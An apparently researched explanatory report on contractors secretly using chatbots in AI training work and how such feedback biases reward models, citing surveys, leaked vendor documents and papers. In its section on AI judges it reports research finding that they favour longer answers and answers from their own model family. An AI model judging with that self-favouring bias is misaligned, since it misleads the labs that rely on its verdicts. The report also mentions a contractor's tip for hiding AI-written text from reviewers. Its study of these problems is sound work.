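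In Prolific's own trial, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. But a tool that wrongly flags one person in 100 would still have more than a one in four chance of flagging none of 124 people. The rates of 1% and below might therefore include few or no automated participants.

University researchers Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, using five tests that anyone can inspect. The share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. It was 14% on Clickworker, one of the platforms that data workers in Egypt use. Among people who took the survey in person, watched by research assistants, 2.4% failed, and the difference between this group and Prolific was small enough to be chance. Some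 of those who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted text, so these percentages are best read as an upper limit on the share of respondents who were AI agents simple enough for the tests to catch.

Mechanical Turk comes out worst in every comparison, but it already had a poor reputation before chatbots were common. In 2022, two psychologists concluded that bots had produced nearly all the responses in their sample. Other researchers have since attributed most such bad data to careless people, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. The site stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so its rates are a poor guide to the platforms labs will use in future.

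### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Platform | Task | Method | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, 2023 | Summarising a medical abstract | Classifier, checked against keystrokes | An AI-written summary | 33–46% of summaries |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific and Mechanical Turk, 2025 | Five-minute survey | Copying, pasting and admissions | AI help with any open answer, even its grammar | 8% and 83.7% of participants |
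| Asher and colleagues | Prolific, 2025 | Three studies with written answers | Keystrokes compared with the final text | Text the participant can't have typed | About 9% of participants |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, 2022–2026 | Studies of all kinds | ChatGPT histories | ChatGPT supplied part of the answer | 1% of submissions, 68% of workers |
| Gordon and colleagues | Ten platforms, 2026 | Survey | Automated check for AI agents | No person answered | 11–16% on Mechanical Turk, 1% or less elsewhere |
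| Zhang and colleagues | Seven platforms, 2026 | Survey | Five tests for AI agents | Failure on any test | 6–41% of respondents |

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers were counting different things. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) complain that people keep confusing three things: a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that completes a survey after someone gives it the link, and an agent that maintains an account and finds surveys by itself. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another has advised it, but the distinction is sound, because a platform could have no agents and still have many people pasting answers from ChatGPT.

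Estimates also depend heavily on what researchers count as evidence of AI use. In a pilot study on Prolific, reported in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants tried to copy or paste something on a page with an open question. People copy text for many reasons, so this is at most an upper limit on AI use. Xu and Malkin required a more suspicious pattern and got 8% on the same platform. Estimates can differ even for the same people and the same task. When Veselovsky and colleagues put no restrictions on Prolific workers, their classifier attributed 28% of summaries to AI, while only 16% of the workers admitted using it.

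The gap between 9% and 1% on Prolific is probably due to the tasks. Asher and colleagues and Xu and Malkin asked for written answers, whereas Sehgal and colleagues covered everything people do on Prolific, including questionnaires so short that opening a chatbot would waste time. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, likewise ranks tasks with a lot of text as the most exposed. Definitions explain some of the rest, because Xu and Malkin would count help with grammar as AI use, and both keystroke methods can pick up text from any chatbot. The gap doesn't come from counting people rather than submissions, because a participant normally takes part in a study once, so 9% of participants is also 9% of the submissions to that study.

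For a lab that buys demonstrations or rubrics, the 8 or 9% from surveys with written answers is a better starting estimate than the 1%. There is no good starting estimate for preference labels, because the keystroke methods can't detect whether a chatbot suggested a click, and the chat histories cover too many other kinds of task.

### From surveys to paid feedback work

There is no published measurement of this kind for vendors' contractors. The closest evidence shows that vendors worry about the problem. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a set of preference labels from people working through Scale AI and Translated, mentions that both vendors took several measures to keep annotators from using language models, but this doesn't show how many annotators got around those measures.

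Feedback work differs from surveys in ways that could raise or lower the rate of AI use. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer and better-paid studies. If that holds for vendors' projects, where a single task can take hours, contractors would use AI more than survey takers do. But longer and better-paid studies may simply involve more writing, and the analysis left out submissions that took over two hours. AEA RCT Registry's *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* describes an ongoing trial, due to end in December 2026, that tests more directly how pay and bonuses affect survey workers' use of AI.

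Feedback work doesn't always pay more than survey work, either. Xu and Malkin's rate of $15 an hour is about what Outlier and Mercor have offered for some of their general work, so applying the survey results to those jobs takes less guesswork than applying them to highly paid specialist ones.

A contractor caught using AI on a long project can lose weeks of future work, while someone caught on Prolific may forfeit only a dollar or two. Vendors also watch contractors more closely. *UI-Vision* (2025) describes a months-long project for which the vendor Turing supplied a team of 70, including quality assurance specialists and managers who reviewed the work alongside the researchers. But a contractor who does the same kind of task every day can work out one good prompt and reuse it hundreds of times. Working out a prompt for a five-minute survey is hardly worth the trouble.

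The task may limit how much a chatbot can help. If a contractor's job is to write requests that models can't yet handle, along with the ideal answers, a chatbot will often get those answers wrong, though it could still draft the rubric. A contractor who has to choose between two answers can paste both into a chatbot and copy its choice, however difficult the question.

The concentration of AI use in a few people may be the finding from Prolific that matters most to a lab. If 5% of contractors are heavy users, as in Sehgal and colleagues' sample, a project with 5,000 people, like Mercor's for Meta, would have about 250 of them. A project with ten specialists would have a 60% chance of having none, but if there were one, that person might supply a tenth of the data. A lab could learn very little from the vendor's average rate about which of these situations it was in.

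## What have AI training companies found among their own contractors?

AI training companies have not published rates of identity fraud, outsourcing or undisclosed AI use among their contractors, so the evidence from inside the industry consists of leaked documents, contractors' accounts to journalists, and the companies' replies. Most of it concerns two vendors, Scale AI and Mercor, and the oldest dates from a few months after ChatGPT's release.

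### Scale AI's work for Google

Scale AI ran a programme called Bulba Experts to help train Google's AI systems. The contractors were supposed to be authorities in their fields. In June 2025 Blum reported in the business magazine Inc. that, according to internal documents, unqualified contractors had flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. Landymore summarises Blum's findings in detail in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

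In the documents, spam meant "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". The last item presumably refers to reasoning that contractors should have written themselves. Someone who submits gibberish only wants the money, while someone who submits incorrect information may be doing their best at a job they aren't qualified for. Because spam covered all of these, even a complete count of Bulba spam would not measure AI use. AI use was common enough, though, that Scale AI advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to recognise AI-written text.

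The account of how these people got in comes from former workers' testimony. One former contributor said that the work often called for advanced degrees that many contributors didn't have. A former queue manager at Remotasks, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, said that clients asked for certain degrees but nobody verified them, and that there were no background checks. The manager also said that many contributors weren't native English speakers, which is poor evidence of cheating but would matter to a client who had paid for native speakers.

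The manager said there were too few staff to track down everyone who submitted rubbish. Former contractors said that many spammers got paid anyway, and that some the company caught came back by using a VPN, which disguises a user's location. The manager recalled that the team that assigned contributors had once "dumped 800 spammers" on the manager's own team, where they spammed every task. The figure is one person's recollection, and it's unclear how anyone knew that all 800 were spammers. But if the story is roughly right, one staffing decision could ruin a project while leaving others at the same vendor unaffected.

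Scale AI also told staff in memos and guidelines to reject or remove contributors from entire countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Its subsidiary Remotasks left Kenya during the period the documents cover. The memos lend some support to Scale AI's claim that it had closed accounts there for breaking the rules, but they don't show that any particular Kenyan worker had cheated. Banning a country also does little to stop spammers who use a VPN.

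Scale AI's spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed the company had clear safeguards to detect and remove spam before customers received anything. The company thus acknowledges that there was spam, so the dispute is about how much of it reached Google. Payment for nonsense suggests that some of it got past the first reviewer, but Scale AI could have filtered it out later. The former contractors saw what was submitted, but not necessarily what the company sent to Google. Google's view of the data isn't known. The two companies parted in 2025 after Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which would have given Google a reason to leave even if the data had been excellent.

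### Removed, suspected and wrongly banned

Business Insider saw further internal documents from Scale AI, including lists of workers. The documents show that the company removed 490 contractors in 2023 and listed thousands of suspected spammers in 2024. It also banned nearly 1,000 people by mistake. To curb cheating, the documents show, Scale AI barred users in some countries from projects, which fits Blum's account.

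Scale AI's fraud figure for 2024 is several times its figure for 2023, but fraud may not have grown that much. The 2023 figure is for people the company removed, while the 2024 figure is for people it suspected, some of whom may have been innocent. The company may also have had more contractors by 2024, or looked harder for fraud. And because some people held duplicate accounts, a list of thousands of names could represent fewer people.

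The mistaken bans are the most informative of the three figures, because companies rarely admit to them. There were about twice as many as there were removals in 2023. If there were 5,000 bans in total, one in five was wrong, but the real total isn't public. The figure also includes only mistakes that Scale AI recognised. Some wrongly banned people probably never complained, or complained without success, so the true number of mistaken bans was presumably higher. That is a reason to take complaints like the one from Outlier's suspended contractor in India seriously.

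### Dismissals from OpenAI projects

The evidence about OpenAI's contractors is more recent and deals more directly with chatbots. Cox spoke to three people working on various OpenAI projects, two of whom said contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter, in which the employer cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Cox doesn't say how many contractors were dismissed.

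On OpenAI's Project Lily, hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Among other things, they check that ChatGPT doesn't flatter the user too much or present itself as too human. A contractor who handed this job to a chatbot would be asking it to judge faults it may well share. Cox doesn't say whether any of the dismissed contractors worked on Project Lily.

One contractor told Cox that they see people using AI "all the time", and that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". "Tons" could mean 50 people or 500, which in a group of 5,000 would be 1% or 10%. Another contractor described Slack channels where colleagues post a piece of work and ask whether it is AI, and said the answer is usually yes. But people post work that already looks suspicious to them, so the answers are weak evidence about the rest of the work. The answers are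 also only colleagues' opinions, which may never be checked.

Two of the people Cox interviewed worked for Mercor. The company replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes an expert from a project once it confirms that they used AI. Mercor did not say how often it removes experts, whether they can join another Mercor project, or what happens to the work they have already submitted. Someone who uses a chatbot for six weeks before a reviewer notices may have supplied a lot of data.

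### Workers who say they get away with it

Dismissals involve people whom a vendor caught, but in June 2026 Matthew Sparkes of New Scientist reported the accounts of people who said they had secretly used chatbots. His article, *People training new AI models admit they just get chatbots to do it*, cites "multiple whistleblowers" and calls the practice "seemingly widespread", in a passage quoted in the blog post *Coprophagia Is Bad For You* (2026). The word "seemingly" matters because a handful of interviews can't show how widespread the practice is.

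One of the workers, whom Sparkes calls Alice, uses ChatGPT to complete training tasks and feels no guilt about it, according to extracts posted by a forum user, Infrapink. She says it's easy to avoid suspicion by telling the chatbot to leave out the usual signs of AI writing, and that "only the sloppiest of users" get caught. Alice knows that she hasn't been caught so far, but she is less able to know how many others have escaped or how many careful users have lost their jobs.

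Another worker, Bob, admits that he broke the rules by using AI on his tasks at Outlier, Scale AI's platform. Outlier then promoted him to a leadership role where he had to catch other people doing the same, partly by looking through screenshots of their desktops. He says that management's attitude varied between "light tolerance" and an outright ban. If that's correct, a rise in the number of workers Outlier removed could reflect stricter managers rather than more AI use.

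Bob's story resembles an older one. Dzieza's *AI Is a Lot of Work* (2023), a passage of which also appears in *Coprophagia Is Bad For You*, describes a Kenyan annotator who decided to stop following the rules after his account was suspended for reasons he didn't understand. By the time he spoke to Dzieza, he was running several accounts with false locations in several countries, working wherever the pay was best, and finishing $10 tasks in minutes with undisclosed help from ChatGPT. That day he was having it rate another chatbot's answers on seven criteria. He said he got high marks for quality.

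If both men told the truth, reviewers gave one of them high marks and managers promoted the other. Similarly, researchers on Prolific approved AI-assisted submissions almost exactly as often as the rest. A vendor that relies on quality scores to find workers who use AI will mostly find those who use it badly, and may promote some of the others to reviewer.

### Why contractors turn to chatbots

Few contractors have explained their reasons, and the reasons differ. The contractor who lost their job on an OpenAI project said they "just needed a little boost" and had felt neither joy in the work nor any sense of contributing to society. The Kenyan annotator had a grievance about his suspension, and he also earned more. If a $10 task takes half an hour by hand and five minutes with a chatbot, using the chatbot raises a worker's earnings from $20 an hour to $120.

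That calculation applies only to workers paid by the task. Workers paid by the hour earn nothing extra by finishing early, and may lose money if no other task is waiting. If they use a chatbot, it is more likely to be because it makes the work easier or lets them meet a time limit.

Varsha Bansal's report for the Guardian, reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), describes workers who rate answers from Google's Gemini through GlobalLogic, a company owned by Hitachi. They earned $16 to $21 an hour, and their deadlines had been getting shorter. One rater, Sawyer, had to complete dozens of tasks a day within 10 minutes each, and said the pressure had led to panic attacks. Nothing suggests that Sawyer cheated, but a chatbot can produce a plausible rating and a paragraph of justification in seconds, which must be tempting to anyone who is falling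 behind.

The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* provides the broadest evidence on working conditions. The union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Of the workers who had an estimated time for each task, more than half felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. This second figure may be more relevant to undisclosed AI use, because a worker who doesn't understand a task can ask a colleague, guess, or use a chatbot, which is always available.

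Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. Eighty-six percent worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. A worker with the median pay and hours who also spent eight unpaid hours a week waiting would effectively earn about $11.75 an hour.

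The union campaigns for these workers, and people with complaints may have been more willing to answer, so the percentages might not hold for data workers in general. Other evidence supports the findings, however. Contractors at Outlier and its competitors told AlgorithmWatch about long gaps between tasks and reduced rates for overtime. Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting* drew on internal correspondence and interviews with five current and former contractors. It found that after Meta invested in Scale AI, Outlier contractors complained of pay cuts, long unpaid onboarding sessions and less work, and that many were leaving.

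Insecure work could make contractors more or less likely to cheat. A contractor who badly needs the income has more reason to avoid being removed from the platform. But if the project may end next week anyway, or come back at lower pay, as Mercor's project for Meta did, a contractor doesn't lose much by getting caught. Some also have little reason to care what happens to the model. In the union's survey, 36% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs.

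Low pay is probably not the whole explanation, since workers on Prolific used ChatGPT more often in the longer, better-paid studies. The union's survey covered working conditions, not cheating, so it can't show whether the workers with the lowest pay or the tightest deadlines are the ones who use AI. Most contractors put up with poor conditions, and an unknown share of them still do the work honestly. Alice's lack of guilt suggests that she uses the chatbot simply because it saves effort and she doesn't expect anyone to notice.

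### Why removals don't give a rate

Contractors have almost certainly used AI repeatedly where the rules forbade it. Scale AI's staff described GPT-generated work in internal documents, where they had no reason to invent it. Mercor publicly describes what it does when it confirms a case. The evidence spans 2023 to 2026 and includes work for both Google and OpenAI.

These cases are not all independent, because Bulba, the lists of removed workers and Bob's time at Outlier all involve Scale AI. So does most of the inside evidence on false identities, such as the unverified degrees, the duplicate accounts and the spammers who returned through VPNs. The OpenAI dismissals concern AI use, and they don't show whether the people dismissed were who they said they were. Vendors about which nothing has leaked may have less cheating, or their lawyers may have been better at preventing leaks.

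The people who talk to journalists aren't a random sample either. A contractor who cheats may like to think that everyone does, and one who spends all day looking for AI in other people's work may overestimate how common it is. Vendors have the opposite bias, because their customers are paying for human judgement.

Removal counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because they depend on how hard a vendor looks as well as on how many people cheat. Suppose a vendor with 10,000 contractors removes 500 for using AI. If it caught every AI user and accused nobody wrongly, 5% of its contractors used AI. If 100 of the removals were mistakes and it caught only one AI user in ten, 4,000 contractors used AI, or 40%. A second vendor with just as many AI users but no checks would have removed nobody.

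## What does false feedback do to a model?

The damage depends on how many answers are false and how they are wrong. Mistakes from contractors who click at random largely cancel out. But when many contractors consult the same chatbot, they tend to make similar mistakes, and the trained model can learn to answer like the chatbot.

### How choices become scores

Labs commonly train reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links people's choices between two answers to a score for each answer:

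P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The left side is the probability that a person will choose answer A over answer B. On the right, r_A and r_B are the rewards, the scores that the reward model gives to A and B. σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where e is about 2.718. It turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, and A's chance rises as its score increases relative to B's.

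The formula can also be reversed to calculate the gap between the two rewards from people's choices. If a fraction P of people choose A, the gap is the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P). When people prefer A 80% of the time, the gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. Training estimates this gap from the labels, which don't show whether a person, an impostor or a chatbot chose them.

### Random answers weaken the signal

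*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a careless contractor as someone who answers some tasks properly and flips a coin on the rest. If people prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time and 30% of labels are coin flips, A wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71% of the time. The inferred reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.90. The reward model still ranks A above B, but it underestimates how much better people think A is.

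Coin flips can shrink the gap but can't reverse it, however many there are. The lab can make up for them by buying more labels. In this example, A's lead over an even split falls from 30 percentage points to 21, so the lab needs about twice as many labels to be as sure as before that people prefer A.

A contractor who deliberately picks the worse answer, as one told Cox they sometimes did, causes more damage. If 30% of labels were the opposite of what people prefer, A would win 62% of the time and the gap would fall to 0.49. The ranking would reverse only if more than half the labels were backwards.

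*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on labels with different amounts of random noise and tested them against clean data. The models got worse as the noise increased, especially on reasoning and difficult chat questions, and performed at about chance level when every label was random. Scores on safety questions held up well until then, probably because the right choice is more obvious.

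Labs already have to cope with noisy feedback. Liu and colleagues cite several studies that put the noise above 20% in many preference datasets, and much of it is presumably honest error or disagreement. A few contractors who click at random may therefore cost the lab money without doing much harm to the model.

### A shared bias can reverse it

Unlike random errors, a chatbot's errors follow a pattern. Suppose people choose the longer of two answers 40% of the time and a chatbot chooses it 90% of the time. If the chatbot supplies a fraction c of the labels, the longer answer is chosen in 0.4 + 0.5c of the comparisons, which is more than half when c is above 0.2.

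When the chatbot supplies 30% of the labels, longer answers win 55% of the time. The reward gap between a longer and a shorter answer rises from −0.41 with honest labels to +0.20, so the reward model favours length even though 70% of the labels came from people who tend to prefer brevity. Buying more labels from the same contractors would only make the wrong result look more certain. If the same 30% had been random, longer answers would have won 43% of the time, and the model would still have learned to be brief.

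A smaller bias can matter too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a bias that raters share because they work under similar conditions. If the bias moves an even split between two responses to 53%, it adds only 0.12 to the reward gap. But the same advantage recurs across a class of prompts, and reinforcement learning then steers the chatbot towards whatever earns it.

### How biased are AI judges?

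The 90% in the example is far more extreme than the averages researchers have measured. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve AI judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. On average, the AI judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and the humans in 60.2%. At those rates, replacing a fifth of the human labels with AI labels would raise the share of comparisons won by the longer answer by only about one percentage point. Since these annotators already preferred longer answers, the AI labels would exaggerate their preference without reversing it.

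The gap was larger than average when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. In those cases, AI judges rating overall quality favored the longer answer by 9.1 points more than humans did. When the lengths were similar, there was almost no difference. If people chose the longer answer 48% of the time and a chatbot did so 57% of the time, the combined labels would favor longer answers once the chatbot supplied about 22% of them. False feedback could therefore realistically reverse a preference where people are almost evenly divided, but the resulting false preference would be weak.

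In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four AI judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the slightly longer one won only 57%. The study had no human judges, so it doesn't show how much of the preference for longer summaries was a mistake. A longer summary may have been better because it contained more information.

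The direction of the bias also depends on the chatbot. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. A lab that doesn't know which chatbot its contractors use can't be sure which way its data is biased.

Judges are also commonly biased by the order in which answers appear. Mikhailov and colleagues showed each pair to the judges in both orders. In 15% of cases, the judge chose whichever answer came first both times, and in 4% whichever came second. Zarei and colleagues found that swapping the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. This bias may do less damage than the length bias. If the lab shuffles the answers, a preference for the first one favours no particular kind of answer, so it acts much like random error.

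AI judges can also favour answers from models in their own family. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve pairings of a judge with a model from the same family, and in nine the judge favoured that model's answers by 5 to 11 points. If a lab asks contractors to compare its model with a competitor's, and they consult the competitor's chatbot, the lab may conclude that its model is further behind than it is.

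Written explanations offer little protection against false feedback. Mikhailov and colleagues asked people to read judges' explanations without seeing the answers and say which verdict each one supported. When the judge's verdict was wrong, readers identified that verdict from 87% of the explanations and the right one from only 2%. A contractor who pastes in both a choice and a reason will therefore usually look consistent, even when the choice is wrong.

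All twelve judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may have different biases. The stronger judges were already much less sensitive to order than the weaker ones. A judge was counted as wrong when it disagreed with a single annotator, whose work a colleague had reviewed, so some of these errors may have been reasonable opinions.

### Several accounts, one opinion

The case for majority voting goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more often than not and they vote independently, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group. Five independent judges who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 84% of the time.

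If one person controls three of the five accounts and gives the same answer on each, that person decides every vote, whatever the two honest contractors answer. The majority is then right only 70% of the time. If the person controls two accounts, the majority is right 78% of the time, the same as if the lab had hired three people instead of five.

Linked accounts also make agreement more common but less informative. Five independent judges agree unanimously 17% of the time, while the group with three linked accounts does so 37% of the time.

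Answers from separate people who use the same chatbot aren't independent, and using different chatbots only partly solves this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. If the models' errors had been independent, their majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72% of the time, hardly better than the best single model.

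Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2 votes. The figure for human annotators was 5.8, so people share mistakes too, but much less.

Better models may share even more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Each was right on 91–93% of a set of comparisons with known answers, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their three votes were worth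 1.4 independent votes by Kohli's formula.

This false agreement can mislead a lab about its own progress. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another when the analysis treated every AI vote as independent, but not when it allowed for shared errors.

### False experts and the wrong country

Majority voting can't make up for expertise the contractors don't have. If five people without medical training each have a 40% chance of spotting the safer of two drug doses, because the dangerous answer sounds more convincing, their majority is right only 32% of the time. Adding more such people makes the majority even less accurate. A chatbot may help an impostor, but probably not enough to replace an expert. Zarei and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI judges agreed with specialists only about two thirds of the time on tasks that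 required expert knowledge.

A false expert who writes rubrics can do more harm than one who compares answers, because a wrong criterion affects every answer that a lab grades with the rubric, while a wrong preference label affects one comparison. If a fake accountant's rubric rewards an outdated tax rule, a model trained with it will learn that rule from thousands of its own attempts.

A worker who lies about their nationality can mislead a lab even if they answer carefully. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether human feedback reflects real preferences, point out that people interpret words like "helpful" differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. These interpretations can differ between cultures, and a consistency check won't reveal the false nationality because anyone who always applies the same interpretation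 will pass.

The risk is greatest in languages with few contractors. Mikhailov and colleagues had a total of 15 annotators for seven languages. When asked which of two answers sounded more natural, the annotators declared a tie 2.5% of the time in Hindi and 95.1% in French. Differences in the languages, tasks or answers may explain part of that gap, and so may the habits of a few annotators. In a group that small, one contractor with a false nationality could noticeably change what the model learns about a language.

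### Uniform answers and a rival's model

Undisclosed AI use affects demonstrations differently, because the model imitates the text itself. Veselovsky and colleagues studied summaries written on Prolific and found that those their classifier attributed to AI scored 45.6% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1% for those attributed to people. A lab that pays a hundred people for demonstrations presumably wants some variety in their answers, and a model that learns from more similar answers has less variety to imitate.

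The chatbot a contractor uses may also belong to a competitor of the client. If the "GPT-generated thought processes" in Scale AI's work for Google got through the checks, they would have taught Google's model to reason like OpenAI's. That wouldn't necessarily have made Google's model worse, since the GPT answers may have been good. But Google would have been paying expert rates for text that anyone could get from ChatGPT, including any mistakes and mannerisms.

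Some traits can pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate data unrelated to owls. A copy of the original model trained on this data also came to prefer owls. The effect disappeared when the two models had different origins, so a rival's chatbot is unlikely to pass on hidden traits this way. The finding is more relevant to contractors who use ChatGPT on an OpenAI project, but only if the model behind ChatGPT and the model being trained share a common base.

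### Does AI-written data make models collapse?

Model collapse is the idea that models deteriorate when developers repeatedly train them on the output of earlier models. With each generation, common patterns become more common, rare ones disappear, and errors build up. Xie and Hu write that collapse is inevitable if developers use only synthetic (model-generated) data, and that even a small proportion can cause it. They also report that keeping enough real data in each round can prevent or limit the damage.

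Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define the term differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 earlier publications. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. One group of researchers called this collapse because the model had got worse, but another group disagreed because the error had levelled off.

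Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming results come from unrealistic experiments in which researchers discard all the old data after each generation. Error doesn't grow without limit when real and synthetic data build up together. They think a catastrophic decline is unlikely, but expect models to lose some rare cases, which could hurt minority groups most. It is unclear how much the models will lose, or how quickly.

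Large-scale evidence is mixed. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 1,000 training runs with different blends of web text and synthetic text. Training on web pages that an AI had rephrased did no measurable harm, and a blend of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same performance 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Textbook-style material that an AI had written from scratch did worse, which fits theories of model collapse. The study covered only one generation and models of up to 3 billion parameters, so slower damage is still possible.

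*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) mentions crowd workers' annotations as one way synthetic data reaches training sets. It cites Veselovsky and colleagues' first experiment, which found AI-written text among workers' summaries but didn't measure the effect on a model. Most research on collapse concerns the huge text collections that models learn from first, and human feedback is tiny by comparison. Preference labels also don't give the model new text to imitate. Demonstrations do, and it is reasonable to worry that a model trained on AI-written ones will lose unusual answers, but nothing published shows that contractors' use of chatbots has caused a model to collapse.

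### Labs use AI feedback on purpose

Labs already train models on AI feedback, so it may seem odd to worry about contractors who supply a little more of it. Kang and colleagues describe synthetic data as increasingly established in the later stages of training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions. A good AI judge can also give better feedback than a tired or unqualified person.

The difference is that a lab can test and correct an AI judge if it knows which labels came from it.

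| | AI judge chosen by the lab | Chatbot used secretly by a contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Model and instructions | The lab selects and records them | The lab doesn't know them, and they may change from task to task |
| Accuracy | The lab can compare it with trusted human labels first | The lab doesn't know there is anything to test |
| Order of the answers | The lab can ask twice, with the order swapped | The contractor has little reason to ask twice |
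| Problems found later | The lab can correct or delete the affected labels | The lab can't tell which labels to correct |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing every pair of answers to an AI judge in both orders and recording a tie if the verdict changes. Zarei and colleagues cut disagreement between verdicts in the two orders by 44–65% when they let judges call two summaries equal and had them consider each criterion separately. A contractor who pastes two answers into an AI and copies its reply takes none of these precautions.

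With records, a lab can also repair the data. In the earlier example, longer answers won 55% of comparisons. A lab that knew 30% of the labels came from a chatbot that chose the longer answer 90% of the time could work out that people chose it only 40% of the time. Without that information, the lab couldn't tell this 55% from the result of honest people slightly preferring longer answers. *ABC-Align* (2026) addresses a more complicated version of this problem. Its simulations include an AI teacher whose preferences differ from people's by an amount the researchers control. A real lab would have to estimate that difference, which requires some labels known to be human.

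Secret AI use does particular harm when it affects the examples used to check AI judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. If contractors used chatbots to label those examples, the lab would be checking one AI against another. The judges would probably appear accurate, because the five best judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' study agreed with each other considerably more than they agreed with humans.

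### When the chatbot does better

Some undisclosed AI output is better than what the contractor would have produced. The summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues attributed to AI kept 40.1% of the important keywords from the original text, compared with 31.2% for the others. Even among the summaries that appeared human, those from workers who had been directly asked not to use AI kept fewer keywords than those from workers who hadn't. A lab that only wants a good summary of a medical paper may therefore get a better one from a contractor who secretly uses AI.

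Chatbots do less well at judging what people prefer, so even a sensible chatbot opinion may be poor evidence of what the public thinks. The three leading models that scored 91–93% in Hossain and colleagues' main test averaged 71% on a set of safety comparisons. In Mikhailov and colleagues' study, the best chatbot judge matched the human verdict 68.8% of the time. Always giving the most common verdict for each language and criterion would have matched it 66% of the time, largely because people so often called a tie on safety and truthfulness.

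A chatbot's labels can also be more accurate than random ones and still do more damage in a large dataset. If a chatbot is right on 70% of comparisons and a contractor flips a coin, a lab with only a few labels should prefer the chatbot's. With many labels, the coin flips largely cancel out, but the chatbot's errors remain because they lean the same way. This is how 30% of labels from a chatbot could reverse the preference for shorter answers when the same number of coin flips could not.

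### What robust training can repair

Researchers have developed training methods that tolerate some false labels. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, introduced one called R3M. It adds a correction to the Bradley–Terry formula for each label:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + δ)

The extra term, δ (delta), allows for the possibility that a contractor chose A for some reason other than its quality. Training penalizes nonzero values of δ, so most of them stay at zero. If a label strongly contradicts what the reward model has learned from the rest of the data, a nonzero δ adds less to the training loss than changing the rewards to fit the label would. The label then has less influence on the model.

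R3M beat standard training on three simulated robot tasks, each tested with three kinds of faulty preference. A version of it also did better on dialogue and summarisation with Llama 2, a language model from Meta. Claude 3, also an AI model, judged the results of the language tests.

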